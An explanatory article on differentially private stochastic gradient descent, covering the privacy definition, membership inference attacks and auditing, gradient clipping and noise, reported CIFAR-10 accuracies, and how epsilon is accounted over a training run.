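# Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) and the auditing of its privacy guarantees

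## What does differential privacy promise about a trained model?

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) trains machine learning models, usually neural networks, while limiting how much any one training example can influence the finished model. Ordinary training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. Each step follows a gradient, a vector computed from a batch of examples that gives the parameter change that would lower the model's error on them. DP-SGD shortens ("clips") any single example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, and adds random noise before taking the step. A number called epsilon, derived by mathematical proof, caps how much anyone can learn from the trained model about whether a particular example was in the training data. Auditing means deliberately attacking such a training procedure to measure how much it leaks, then comparing the measurement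 with the proven limit.

People train models with differential privacy because models trained in the ordinary way can reveal their training data. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the combined text. The model was too small to store the text verbatim, and they stopped training before it began to overfit. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits of the number, the model still produced the remaining digits.

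*The Secret Sharer* also planted sentences such as "The random number is 281265017" and compared the inserted number with the others that might have been inserted. The model gave the inserted number the highest probability, about fifteen times that of the runner-up. A planted record like this is called a canary. The auditor chooses it and inserts it at random in order to test for its presence later. *The Secret Sharer* scores a canary by its "exposure", which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates minus the base-2 logarithm of the canary's rank. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses that score for fine-tuned language models. Early stopping and dropout, two common remedies for overfitting, did not prevent the memorisation in 2018, but differentially private training did, though it made the model somewhat less useful.

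### Membership inference

A model can leak information about a training record without reproducing it. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine from the model whether a given record was in its training data. Statisticians first studied such attacks on medical datasets and called them tracing. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) defines the machine learning version as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker queries the model and guesses which it was. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker correctly calls members, and the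 false positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly calls members.

Counting correct guesses overall is a bad way to score the game. The simplest attack calls a record a member when the model's error on it is low. Against an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, this rule was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest error, where the attacker should be most confident. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members. It did well only at recognising non-members.

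Carlini and colleagues instead built LiRA, an attack that accounts for some records being harder to fit than others. The attacker trains 256 models of the same type, half with the target record and half without, and measures each model's confidence in the record's correct label. The attacker then compares how probable the real model's confidence would be in each group. On CIFAR-10 this raised overall accuracy only to 63.8%, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% it found 8.4% of the members. On the harder CIFAR-100 it found 27.6% at the same false positive rate. Papers now conventionally report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, as *LeakBoost* (2026) does. This measure suits privacy because an attack that reliably exposes a few people does more harm than one that guesses slightly better than chance about everyone.

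### The definition

Differential privacy (DP) is a condition on a random procedure, here the whole of training, and so no inspection of one finished model can settle whether it holds. Call the procedure M, and let S and S′ be neighbouring datasets, meaning that they differ in one record. In the form that Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, give, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if for every such pair, and for every set E of possible outputs,

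P[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

The datasets are fixed, and all the probability comes from the random choices within training. Epsilon bounds the factor by which one record can change the probability of any outcome. Delta is a small additive allowance. Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025) point out in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* that even publishing one of n records, picked at random, satisfies the definition with δ = 1/n. Practitioners therefore set delta well below 1/n.

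The condition has to hold for every pair of neighbours, including datasets nobody would ever collect. Differential privacy doesn't protect a person against conclusions that would follow without their data. Dwork (2011) gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would have risen whether or not she took part in the study, and differential privacy limits only the difference that taking part makes.

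"Differ in one record" has three common meanings. Under add-or-remove, one dataset has a record that the other lacks. Under replacement, the datasets are the same size but have a different record in one position. Under zero-out, a blank replaces the record, and in DP-SGD the blank contributes a gradient of zero (*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, 2026).

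Add-or-remove matches the question a person would ask when deciding whether to opt out, but it makes the two datasets different sizes, which *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) calls somewhat inconvenient for model training. Zero-out keeps the sizes equal and means much the same thing. Replacement amounts to a removal followed by an addition, so *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) says the same epsilon is roughly twice as strong a guarantee under replacement as under the other two. An auditor who trains with and without a canary and compares the result with an epsilon proved for replacement is comparing different quantities.

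### Epsilon as a limit on an attacker

The definition turns into a statement about attacks with almost no work. Let E be the set of models that lead a given attacker to answer "member". If the record was in the training data, the probability of E is the attacker's true positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the probability of E is the false positive rate (FPR). Substituting these into the definition gives the direct inequality:

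TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

Now take the models that lead the attacker to answer "non-member", and swap the two datasets. That gives the mirror inequality:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ.

Both hold for every attack, whatever its computing power. They hold even when the attacker knows the training procedure and every record in the dataset except the one in question. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) calls this attacker the "strong adversary."

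If such an attacker starts with even odds that the record was present, and δ is zero, a "member" verdict is correct with probability TPR/(TPR + FPR), which is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The table gives this maximum, along with the highest true positive rate that each inequality allows at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The true positive rate cannot exceed the lower of those two limits.

| Epsilon | Greatest certainty from a 50-50 prior | TPR cap, direct inequality | TPR cap, mirror inequality |
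|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27% | 63.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.74% | 86.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 298% (no limit) | 99.97% |

An attacker who wrongly flags one non-member in a thousand can correctly identify at most 2.7 members in a thousand at epsilon 1, and 7.4 at epsilon 2. At epsilon 8, the direct inequality caps the true positive rate at 298%, which is no restriction, so the limit comes from the mirror inequality, under which the attacker must miss at least about one member in 3,000. The mirror inequality is the tighter of the two when the false positive rate exceeds 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 27% for epsilon 1 but only 0.034% for epsilon 8. LiRA's true positive rate of 8.4%, against a model trained without differential privacy, is well below the epsilon-8 cap.

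An attacker's confidence also depends on the starting odds of membership, which a "member" verdict can multiply by at most e^ε when δ is zero. An attacker who starts with a 1% estimate of membership can reach about 7% at ε = 2 and about 97% at ε = 8. When δ is above zero, the attacker can sometimes exceed this limit. The direct inequality then permits a true positive rate of δ with no false positives, so the attacker may be certain of membership with a probability of at most δ.

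### Trade-off functions and Gaussian DP

A pair (ε, δ) is a crude summary of what an attacker can do. The full description is the trade-off function, which gives the lowest false negative rate (1 − TPR) that any attacker can reach at each false positive rate α. The higher this function lies, the harder the two datasets are to tell apart. Dong and colleagues show that an (ε, δ) guarantee is the same thing as requiring the trade-off function to stay on or above

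max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε·α, e^−ε·(1 − δ − α)}.

The second term is the direct inequality rearranged and the third is the mirror inequality, so the guarantee consists of two straight lines that meet at a corner. The true curve for a procedure that adds normally distributed noise is smooth and can lie far above the two lines.

Gaussian DP replaces the lines with a curve of the right shape. A procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian DP if telling neighbouring datasets apart from its output is at least as hard as deciding, from a single draw, whether a number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both of variance 1. The trade-off function for those two distributions is

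G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For a single number released with Gaussian noise the match is exact: if one record can move the number by at most Δ, noise of standard deviation Δ/μ gives μ-Gaussian DP and nothing better. Dong and colleagues regard μ up to 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline. At μ = 3 an attacker can hold both error rates to 7% at once, and they call that basically non-private.

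The choice of summary can greatly change how risky a training run appears. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) computes the whole trade-off function from the settings of a DP-SGD run that reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a stated epsilon of 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. At a false positive rate of 10%, no attack on this run can have a true positive rate above 61%. The epsilon and delta alone give a limit of 99.95%, slightly below the table's 99.97% because the recomputed epsilon is nearer 7.5. The curve for μ = 1.57 fits the run almost perfectly, and its formula limits the true positive rate to 6.4% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A stated epsilon of 8 is therefore much less alarming than the table suggests, provided that the procedure is DP-SGD and the full curve is available. An (ε, δ) pair alone, with delta above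 zero, does not imply any finite μ.

The same paper points out that epsilons computed at different deltas cannot be compared. For Gaussian noise, an epsilon of 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is slightly more private than an epsilon of 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ (μ is 1.26 for the first and 1.31 for the second). The paper recommends reporting μ instead. The argument looks strong for DP-SGD, but nearly everyone still reports epsilon and delta, and most audits use them too.

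### What carries over to the finished model

Two properties make the definition usable for a process as long and complicated as training. The first is post-processing, which means that anything computed from the output of a private procedure, without going back to the data, is at least as private as that output. Predictions made with a DP-SGD model therefore keep its guarantee, as do compressed copies of the model. A membership inference attack is also a computation on the output, so the guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

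The second is composition. If several private procedures run on the same data, together they are still private, but with a larger epsilon and delta. DP-SGD uses the data in each of its thousands of steps, so a method or program called a privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss across steps to get the final guarantee.

### Provable and audited epsilon

That final figure is the provable epsilon. It is an upper bound that holds against every attacker the proof covers, provided the proof is correct and the code meets its assumptions. In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) describe privacy analysis as putting an upper bound on the chance that any adversary guesses the dataset correctly, and they build actual adversaries to put a lower bound on that chance. The audited epsilon is the lower bound on epsilon implied by an attack's measured success, at a stated level of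 confidence.

On CIFAR-10, for example, LiRA achieved a true positive rate of 8.4% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a ratio of 84. If delta is negligible, the direct inequality then requires e^ε to be at least 84, so epsilon must be at least 4.4. This result would refute a claim that the training procedure had an epsilon of 2, subject to sampling error, which a proper audit converts into a confidence bound. It would not refute a claim of 8, but it would not support one either, because ordinary training has no finite epsilon and a better attack could always raise the lower bound above 4.4.

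When the audited epsilon is close to the provable one, the audit is called tight, and a sharper proof or a stronger attack could improve the estimate only a little under the same assumptions. When it is higher, there is an error in the proof, the code or the audit. Usually it is lower, which does not show that the guarantee holds. The confidence level applies only to the audit's lower bound on epsilon, so a result of "at least 0.5, with 95% confidence" is equally consistent with a true epsilon of 0.6 and one of 60. The literature sometimes overstates what such a result shows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025), for example, states that if the auditor fails to refute a guarantee, programmers and clients can be assured, at some level of confidence, that the implementation satisfies it.

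## How does DP-SGD clip gradients and add noise?

DP-SGD adds noise at every training step, where it is easy to limit the effect of any one example. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) chose this approach in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* over training the model normally and adding noise to the finished parameters. Nobody has a useful limit on how far one example can shift the final parameters of a neural network, and noise sized for the worst case would ruin the model.

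Abadi and colleagues (2016) credit Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate (2013) and Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014) with earlier versions of the approach. Earlier work had mostly handled models with few parameters and a convex error surface (roughly, one with a single valley), or had trained neural networks with an enormous privacy loss. Abadi and colleagues put the total privacy loss of one 2015 system for training on handwritten digits at several thousand per participant. Their own version, now called DP-SGD, trained networks at single-digit epsilons, largely because they used a tighter calculation of epsilon.

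### One step, line by line

Training starts from random parameters and repeats these lines for a fixed number of steps:

1. Choose a batch by Poisson sampling. Each of the n training examples enters with probability q, independently of the others, so the batch size varies around an average of qn.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is its ordinary Euclidean length and C is the clipping norm. A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction. A shorter one stays as it is.
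4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. For every parameter in the model, draw a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σC, and add it to the sum. The factor σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by the expected batch size, qn.
7. Multiply by the learning rate η, which sets the size of the step, and subtract the result from the parameters θ.

As a formula, with ξ standing for a vector of independent draws from the standard normal distribution:

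θ_new = θ − (η/qn) · ( Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + σC·ξ ).

A privacy accountant then works out epsilon from q, σ, the number of steps and the chosen delta.

Line 6 divides by the expected batch size, qn, rather than the number of examples actually drawn. McMahan, Andrew and colleagues (2018), in *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures*, use qn because it is fixed and gives an unbiased estimate of the average clipped gradient over the whole dataset. The actual batch size depends on who is in the data, and they warn against releasing it without adding noise to it as well. Some software does not divide by qn, which can affect the privacy guarantee.

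### A step by hand

Take a model with two parameters and a batch of two examples, whose gradients are (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4). Let C = 1 and σ = 1. The gradients have lengths 5 and 0.5. The first is longer than C, so clipping divides it by 5, giving (0.6, 0.8). The second stays the same. The clipped sum is (0.9, 1.2).

Suppose the two noise draws are −0.5 and 0.7. The noisy sum is then (0.4, 1.9), and dividing by an expected batch size of 2 gives (0.2, 0.95). With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters change by (−0.02, −0.095). Ordinary training would have averaged the raw gradients to (1.65, 2.2) and changed the parameters by (−0.165, −0.22).

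Suppose an attacker sees the noisy sum, knows the second example, and wants to find out whether the first was in the batch. Without the first example, the clipped sum would have been (0.3, 0.4). The two possible sums differ by (0.6, 0.8), so only the noisy sum's position along that direction helps the attacker. Along that direction, the clipped sum lies at 1.5 with the first example and at 0.5 without it, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The noisy sum lies at 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.76. This value is about 2.1 times as probable with the example as without it, so an attacker who started from even odds would now be 68% sure that the example was in the batch.

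### Why clip every gradient, and why add noise as well?

Without clipping, the first example would have shifted the sum by 5 instead of 1, and another might have shifted it by 5,000. Ordinary training often uses clipping too, for stability, but Abadi and colleagues point out that clipping the average gradient is usually enough for that purpose. Clipping only the average would require much more noise for privacy, because one example with an enormous gradient could reverse the clipped average, changing it by up to 2C. Clipping each gradient first and then dividing the sum by, say, 4,096 limits the change to C/4,096, so the same privacy needs about 8,000 times less noise.

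This limit is for adding or removing a record. Replacing one can shift the clipped sum by 2C.

Clipping alone does not protect privacy. Without noise, the sum in the worked step is exactly (0.9, 1.2) if the first example is in the batch and exactly (0.3, 0.4) if it isn't, so an attacker who sees the sum can tell whether the example was included. Choosing the batch at random helps only a little. The example is included with probability q, and when it is, the output will generally be one that could not have occurred without it. No finite epsilon can bound the probability ratio for such an output, so delta would have to be about q. For batches of 4,096 from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, delta would be about 8% for a single step, when it should be well below 1 in 50,000.

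The noise has to scale with C because privacy depends on the ratio of the greatest possible shift to the noise. The shift is at most C and the noise has standard deviation σC, so the ratio is at most 1/σ for any C. C therefore plays no part in the privacy accounting, as Mohammady, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *LAP2*. If the record were certain to be in the batch, one step would satisfy μ-Gaussian DP with μ = 1/σ.

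The number of parameters does not affect the privacy guarantee either. The noise has the same spread in every direction, so the attacker can ignore every direction except that of the target's gradient, as in the worked step. Abadi and colleagues' proof reduces the problem to one dimension in the same way.

Normal noise suits clipping by Euclidean length especially well. The main alternative, Laplace noise, usually requires a limit on the sum of a gradient's absolute entries. That sum can be √d times the Euclidean length in a model with d parameters, or 1,000 times with a million parameters. Mohammady and colleagues found a way to analyse Laplace noise under Euclidean clipping. When they fine-tuned a language model to classify sentiment at an epsilon of 0.54, their method gave 87.9% accuracy, slightly more than normal noise at 87.2% and far more than standard Laplace noise at 49.0%.

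### Noise and signal in a larger model

The noise vector is much longer in a large model than in one with two parameters. For a model with a million parameters, an expected batch size of 4,096, and still C = 1 and σ = 1, the noise is a vector of a million independent draws, and its length is close to √1,000,000 = 1,000. If 4,096 clipped gradients all have length 1 and point the same way, their sum has length 4,096, the maximum for a batch of that size. If they all have length 1 but are at right angles to each other, the sum has length √4,096 = 64. The noise is therefore about a quarter as long as the sum in the first case and about 16 times as long in the second. With a batch of 256, the noise would be about four times as long as even the longest possible sum.

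Training can still work because nearly all of this noise points in irrelevant directions. Along the gradient's direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only 1. The noise is also drawn independently at each step, so it partly cancels out. Over 1,000 steps, the accumulated noise grows to about 31,600, while a gradient that never changed direction could add up to 4.1 million. Real gradients change direction, so they add up to less.

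Strict privacy makes the ratio much worse. In *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes*, Tang, Panda and colleagues (2023) needed a noise multiplier of 9.3 to reach an epsilon of 1 on CIFAR-10. In the million-parameter model, that multiplier would give the noise a length of 9,300, more than twice the maximum length of the signal.

### What the method costs

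Clipping biases the gradient. Suppose a model has one parameter, and three examples have gradients of 5, −1 and −1. The true sum is 3, but with C = 1 the clipped sum is −1, so the step goes the wrong way. A larger C reduces this bias but adds more noise. The bias also lowers accuracy. Tang and colleagues list 88.9% on CIFAR-10 for a network trained with clipping but no noise. The same type of network normally exceeds 94%, though the training recipes also differ somewhat.

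The noise grows with the number of parameters. For d parameters and a batch of size B, its expected squared length after division by B is dσ²C²/B², as Zhang (2026) sets out in *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?*. Larger models can still be more accurate, although many researchers had concluded from this growth in noise that private training needs small ones. In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) compared two sizes of Wide-ResNet, a standard image network, and the larger one usually did better. At an epsilon of 8, the 40-layer network reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 and the 16-layer one 79.5%. The smaller network was ahead only at an epsilon of 1, by 0.4 points.

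*Equivariant Differentially Private Deep Learning* (2023) still argues for sparser models. Its networks need fewer parameters because they have image symmetries built in. It reports beating the best previous CIFAR-10 results by up to 9.2% at an epsilon of 2, though some of that margin may come from its reruns of De and colleagues' models, which differed from the published figures by up to about 3%. The two results are compatible, because extra parameters always add noise and help only if they improve the gradient by more than that noise. Zhang found that 10% of a model's parameters accounted for 86.4% of the squared length of its gradient, and proposes a short private warm-up to identify such parameters, then training only those.

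DP-SGD can use much more memory than ordinary training because it needs every example's gradient separately, while ordinary software computes the batch's average gradient directly. For a model with a million parameters, one gradient takes about 4 megabytes, so storing 4,096 of them takes 16 gigabytes. Abadi and colleagues reduced the memory needed by processing a large batch in small pieces and adding noise only once, after the last piece. Another option, which McMahan and colleagues built into the TensorFlow Privacy library, is to average the gradients of several examples before clipping. They found that smaller groups often give a better model but slow training down. Either way, DP-SGD can require a lot of computation. According to Tang and colleagues, one private run on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, took four days on 32 high-end GPUs.

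DP-SGD also rules out batch normalisation, which until recently was part of almost every image network. Batch normalisation rescales the network's internal values using averages over the whole batch, so each example's gradient depends on all the other examples. Removing one record would change every gradient in the batch. Even after clipping, each remaining gradient could move by as much as 2C, so in a large batch the sum could move by thousands of times C, while the noise is calibrated to a shift of at most C.

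Each step uses some of the privacy budget, so the trainer has to stop when the budget runs out, even if the model is still improving.

### Remedies

De and colleagues added several fixes one at a time to a 40-layer Wide-ResNet and measured how much each one helped. They trained the network on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 8 and tested it on held-out images. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above.

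| Change | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline: no batch normalisation, batch of 256 | 50.8% |
| Group normalisation | 66.3% |
| Batch of 4,096 | 70.0% |
| Weight standardisation | 71.2% |
| 16 augmented versions of each image | 78.4% |
| Parameter averaging | 79.7% |

The largest gain came from replacing batch normalisation. Group normalisation rescales values within a single image, so each image's gradient stays independent of the others. Weight standardisation rescales the network's weights and doesn't involve other images either.

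Large batches help because the noise on line 5 doesn't depend on how many gradients are in the sum. But a larger q increases the privacy loss of each step, so the trainer must compensate with a larger σ or fewer steps. In 2016, Abadi and colleagues suggested a batch of about √n, or 224 for CIFAR-10, although their own runs on that dataset did poorly at 600 and needed 2,000 or more. De and colleagues kept seeing improvement up to 16,384, about a third of the training set.

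Augmentation means training on altered versions of an image, such as cropped or flipped ones. The usual practice, using one random version per step, lowered accuracy under DP-SGD, probably because it makes the gradients more variable. De and colleagues average the gradients from 16 versions of each image and clip the average, so the image still contributes one vector of length at most C. Clipping the 16 gradients separately would multiply the image's influence. Averaging them first takes more computing time but doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

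Parameter averaging uses a running average of the parameters over many steps as the final model, which smooths out some of the noise. This does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the standard proof already covers an attacker who can see every intermediate model, and averaging those models is only post-processing.

Tuning the clipping threshold C matters less than one might expect. Abadi and colleagues recommend setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. De and colleagues fix C at 1, and divide the clipped gradients by C so that changing C doesn't change the step size. They note earlier findings that a wide range of values works about equally well, as long as C is small enough and the learning rate is adjusted to compensate. If that is right, reducing noise matters more than avoiding the bias that clipping introduces.

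Choosing C, σ or the learning rate by trying out values on the private data also leaks information, and McMahan and colleagues say that the trainer should count this privacy loss. De and colleagues state that they did not count it, so their epsilon of 8 covers the final run but not the many runs used to choose its settings.

Later work tries to reduce the noise's effect on accuracy. *DiSK* (Zhang, Bu and colleagues, 2024) treats each noisy gradient as an imperfect measurement and combines it with past estimates using a Kalman filter. At an epsilon of 8, this raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from the paper's own baseline of 63% to 75%, still below the 81.4% that De and colleagues had already published. Other methods correlate the noise across steps instead of drawing it afresh each time. *Beyond Square Roots* (2026) improves on earlier methods of this kind and reports higher accuracy on CIFAR-10.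 *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) changes the rule for updating the parameters. On CIFAR-10 it beat other adaptive methods, but at the higher noise levels it only matched or slightly exceeded plain DP-SGD.

The most effective remedy is to start from a model pre-trained on public data. The noise does the most harm early in training, and pre-training skips that stage. The trainer can also freeze most of the network and update only the last layer, which has far fewer parameters and so receives less noise. But epsilon then covers only the private data used for fine-tuning, so anyone whose data was in the "public" set gets no protection.

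### Accuracy on images

The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Work | Extra data | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abadi and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | – | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| De and colleagues | none | 56.8% | 65.9% | 73.5% | 81.4% |
| Tang and colleagues | computer-generated patterns | 72.3% | 77.3% | 81.9% | 85.3% |
| De and colleagues | ImageNet | 94.7% | 95.4% | 96.1% | 96.7% |

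The 2016 figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they overstate how well DP-SGD performed because Abadi and colleagues applied it only to the upper layers of their network. They took the lower layers from a model trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs. The same network reached about 80% accuracy without privacy. De and colleagues reached 81.4% with DP-SGD and no outside data, using a network that exceeds 95% when trained without privacy. The best non-private result that Tang and colleagues cite, from a much larger model, is 99.5%.

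Tang and colleagues generate patterns from random processes, such as an untrained image generator. The patterns use no real photographs, so there is nobody's privacy to protect. The researchers first train a network to extract features from these patterns, then spend a small part of the privacy budget training the final layer and the rest training the whole network. This pretraining added 12.5 points at an epsilon of 1 but only 2.7 points without noise.

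This is still about the best anyone has done on CIFAR-10 without public images. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) call it the state of the art in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*. In August 2026, Modi, Balaji and colleagues wrote in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that no algorithm had achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and provable privacy than DP-SGD. They give only 60% as the best accuracy at an epsilon of about 1, which omits Tang and colleagues' result.

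*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher accuracy: 83.0% at an epsilon of 1 and 88.2% at an epsilon of 4. Its method adds noise to the network's predictions instead of its gradients. Its epsilons aren't comparable with those of DP-SGD because it protects the images but treats their labels as public, while DP-SGD protects both.

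Pre-training on public photographs almost closes the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10. Tang and colleagues cite 99.0% at an epsilon of 1 for a model pre-trained on ImageNet, and 98.8% for one pre-trained on JFT, an internal Google collection that counts as public only because the privacy guarantee doesn't cover it. The JFT model gained just 0.04 points when epsilon rose from 1 to 8, which suggests that the private images added little. DP-SGD may not be necessary here. *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a public image encoder to turn the private images into lists of numbers, generates synthetic lists with differential privacy, and trains an ordinary small network on those. The paper reports the best accuracy on standard benchmarks at the same privacy levels.

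These numbers may not carry over well to data that people want to protect. Mokhtari and colleagues point out that ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both consist of everyday objects, whereas hospital scans may not resemble anything in a public collection. They also recommend reporting how well a pre-trained model performs without seeing any private images (an epsilon of 0), because some published private results are worse than this baseline.

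The gap is wider on harder image sets when there are no public photographs to start from. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, Tang and colleagues reached 55.0% accuracy at an epsilon of 8, against 71.7% with clipping but no noise. On ImageNet they reached 39.4%, just above the previous best of 39.2%. The gap was smaller on a small set of skin images, where they reached 75.9% at an epsilon of 7.42, against 79.3% without noise. Overall accuracy can also hide larger losses in some classes. On EyePACS, a set of retinal photographs for diagnosing diabetic eye disease, Zhang found that standard DP-SGD largely stopped recognising the rarer classes, and that updating fewer parameters partly restored that ability.

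## How is epsilon calculated for a whole training run?

The provable epsilon of a DP-SGD run depends only on the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q, the number of steps T and the chosen delta, so a trainer can calculate it before training starts. McMahan and colleagues suggest running the accountant repeatedly with different settings until it gives the desired epsilon.

Abadi and colleagues use an example with q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵. This could be a run on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, with an average batch of 600 and 100 passes over the data. The calculation starts with the privacy loss from one step for a record that is certain to be in the batch, then accounts for random sampling, and finally adds up the loss over all 10,000 steps.

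### One step without sampling

The noisy sum's position along the record's gradient, measured in units of the clipping norm C, is a number z drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In the worst case, the mean of z is 1 with the record and 0 without it. The privacy loss of an output is the natural logarithm of the ratio between its probability density with the record and its density without it, which here equals (2z − 1)/(2σ²). Because z can be any number, the loss has no upper limit, so no finite epsilon holds with δ = 0 and a positive delta is needed to cover the extreme outputs.

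For normal noise the exact relation between the two is known. Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019) use it in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* to turn μ into epsilon and delta:

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

With σ = 4, one step has μ = 1/σ = 0.25, which gives an epsilon of 0.93 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

The squares of the μ values add up across steps with normal noise. If every step used the whole dataset, 10,000 steps would have a total μ of 0.25 × √10,000 = 25, and epsilon would be about 418. An epsilon that large gives practically no protection, so nearly all of the privacy in this example comes from the sampling.

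### Why random sampling lowers the cost

A record affects a training step only if it is in the batch, which happens with probability q. If an output is r times as probable when the record is in the batch as when it is not, then the record's presence in the dataset makes that output only 1 − q + q·r times as probable.

In the two-parameter step worked by hand earlier, r was about 2.1, and an attacker who started from even odds ended up 68% sure. With q = 0.01, the ratio falls to 1.011 and the same attacker ends up 50.3% sure.

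The same reasoning converts a whole guarantee. A step that is (ε, δ)-private for records in the batch is (ε′, qδ)-private for records in the dataset, where

ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)).

When ε is small, sampling reduces it to about qε, where q is the sampling rate. In the example, one unsampled step has an epsilon of 1.18 at δ = 10⁻⁷, and sampling reduces this to 0.022 at δ = 10⁻⁹. Sampling reduces a large epsilon by a smaller factor. At the same sampling rate, an epsilon of 8 falls only to 3.4, so sampling cannot make up for very weak noise.

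Part of the gain comes from using the record in fewer steps, about 100 of the 10,000. If an attacker knew which 100, μ would be 0.25 × √100 = 2.5, and epsilon would be about 13. The rest of the gain comes from the attacker not knowing which steps used the record, which brings epsilon below 1. Publishing which records were in each batch removes that second part.

### Composition: from 223 down to about 1

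The methods for adding up the steps differ enormously in how much they overstate the cost. For the example, at δ = 10⁻⁵, they give:

| Method | Epsilon | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 223 | upper bound |
| Advanced composition | 9.34 | upper bound |
| Moments accountant, or Rényi DP with the original conversion | 1.26 | upper bound |
| Rényi DP with a sharper conversion | 1.04 | upper bound |
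| Saddle-point calculation | 0.95 | close estimate |
| Gaussian DP central limit formula | 0.94 | approximation, slightly low |

Basic composition adds up the epsilons and deltas of all the steps, which gives a total epsilon of 10,000 × 0.0223 = 223. This is an overestimate because it assumes that every step leaks as much as possible, always in the same direction. Some outputs suggest that an example was in the training data and others suggest that it wasn't, so much of this evidence cancels out.

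Advanced composition takes the cancelling into account. In *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021) give the standard form: k repetitions of an (ε, δ) procedure are (ε′, kδ + δ′)-private, where

ε′ = ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

When the per-step ε is small, the first term dominates, so the total ε grows with the square root of the number of steps. Abadi and colleagues report a total of 9.34 for the example. They seem to have used the approximation that sampling reduces a step's ε to qε, which gives almost exactly their figure. With the logarithmic formula for sampling, the same theorem gives about 17, so their comparison if anything favors the older method.

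Both theorems describe each step by only a single (ε, δ) pair. A step with Gaussian noise satisfies a whole curve of such pairs, and picking one discards the information in the others, including the fact that large privacy losses are rare.

### The moments accountant and Rényi DP

Abadi and colleagues kept more of that information with their moments accountant, which tracks the average of e^(k × privacy loss) for a range of values of k. The logarithms of these averages add up over steps, even when each step depends on the output of the last. After the last step, Markov's inequality turns each total into a limit on the probability of a large loss, and the accountant uses the tightest limit. They found that values of k up to 32 were enough.

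Mironov (2017) turned the same idea into a privacy definition in *Rényi Differential Privacy*. The Rényi divergence of order λ > 1 between two distributions P and Q is

D_λ(P‖Q) = (1/(λ − 1)) · ln E[(P(x)/Q(x))^λ], with x drawn from Q.

A procedure is (λ, ρ)-Rényi differentially private (RDP) if this divergence is at most ρ for its output distributions on any two neighbouring datasets. A high order gives more weight to rare outputs with extreme probability ratios, and at infinite order the definition becomes ordinary differential privacy with δ = 0. If two procedures have values ρ₁ and ρ₂ at the same order, together they have ρ₁ + ρ₂. Mironov's conversion back to epsilon and delta is

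ε = ρ + ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1).

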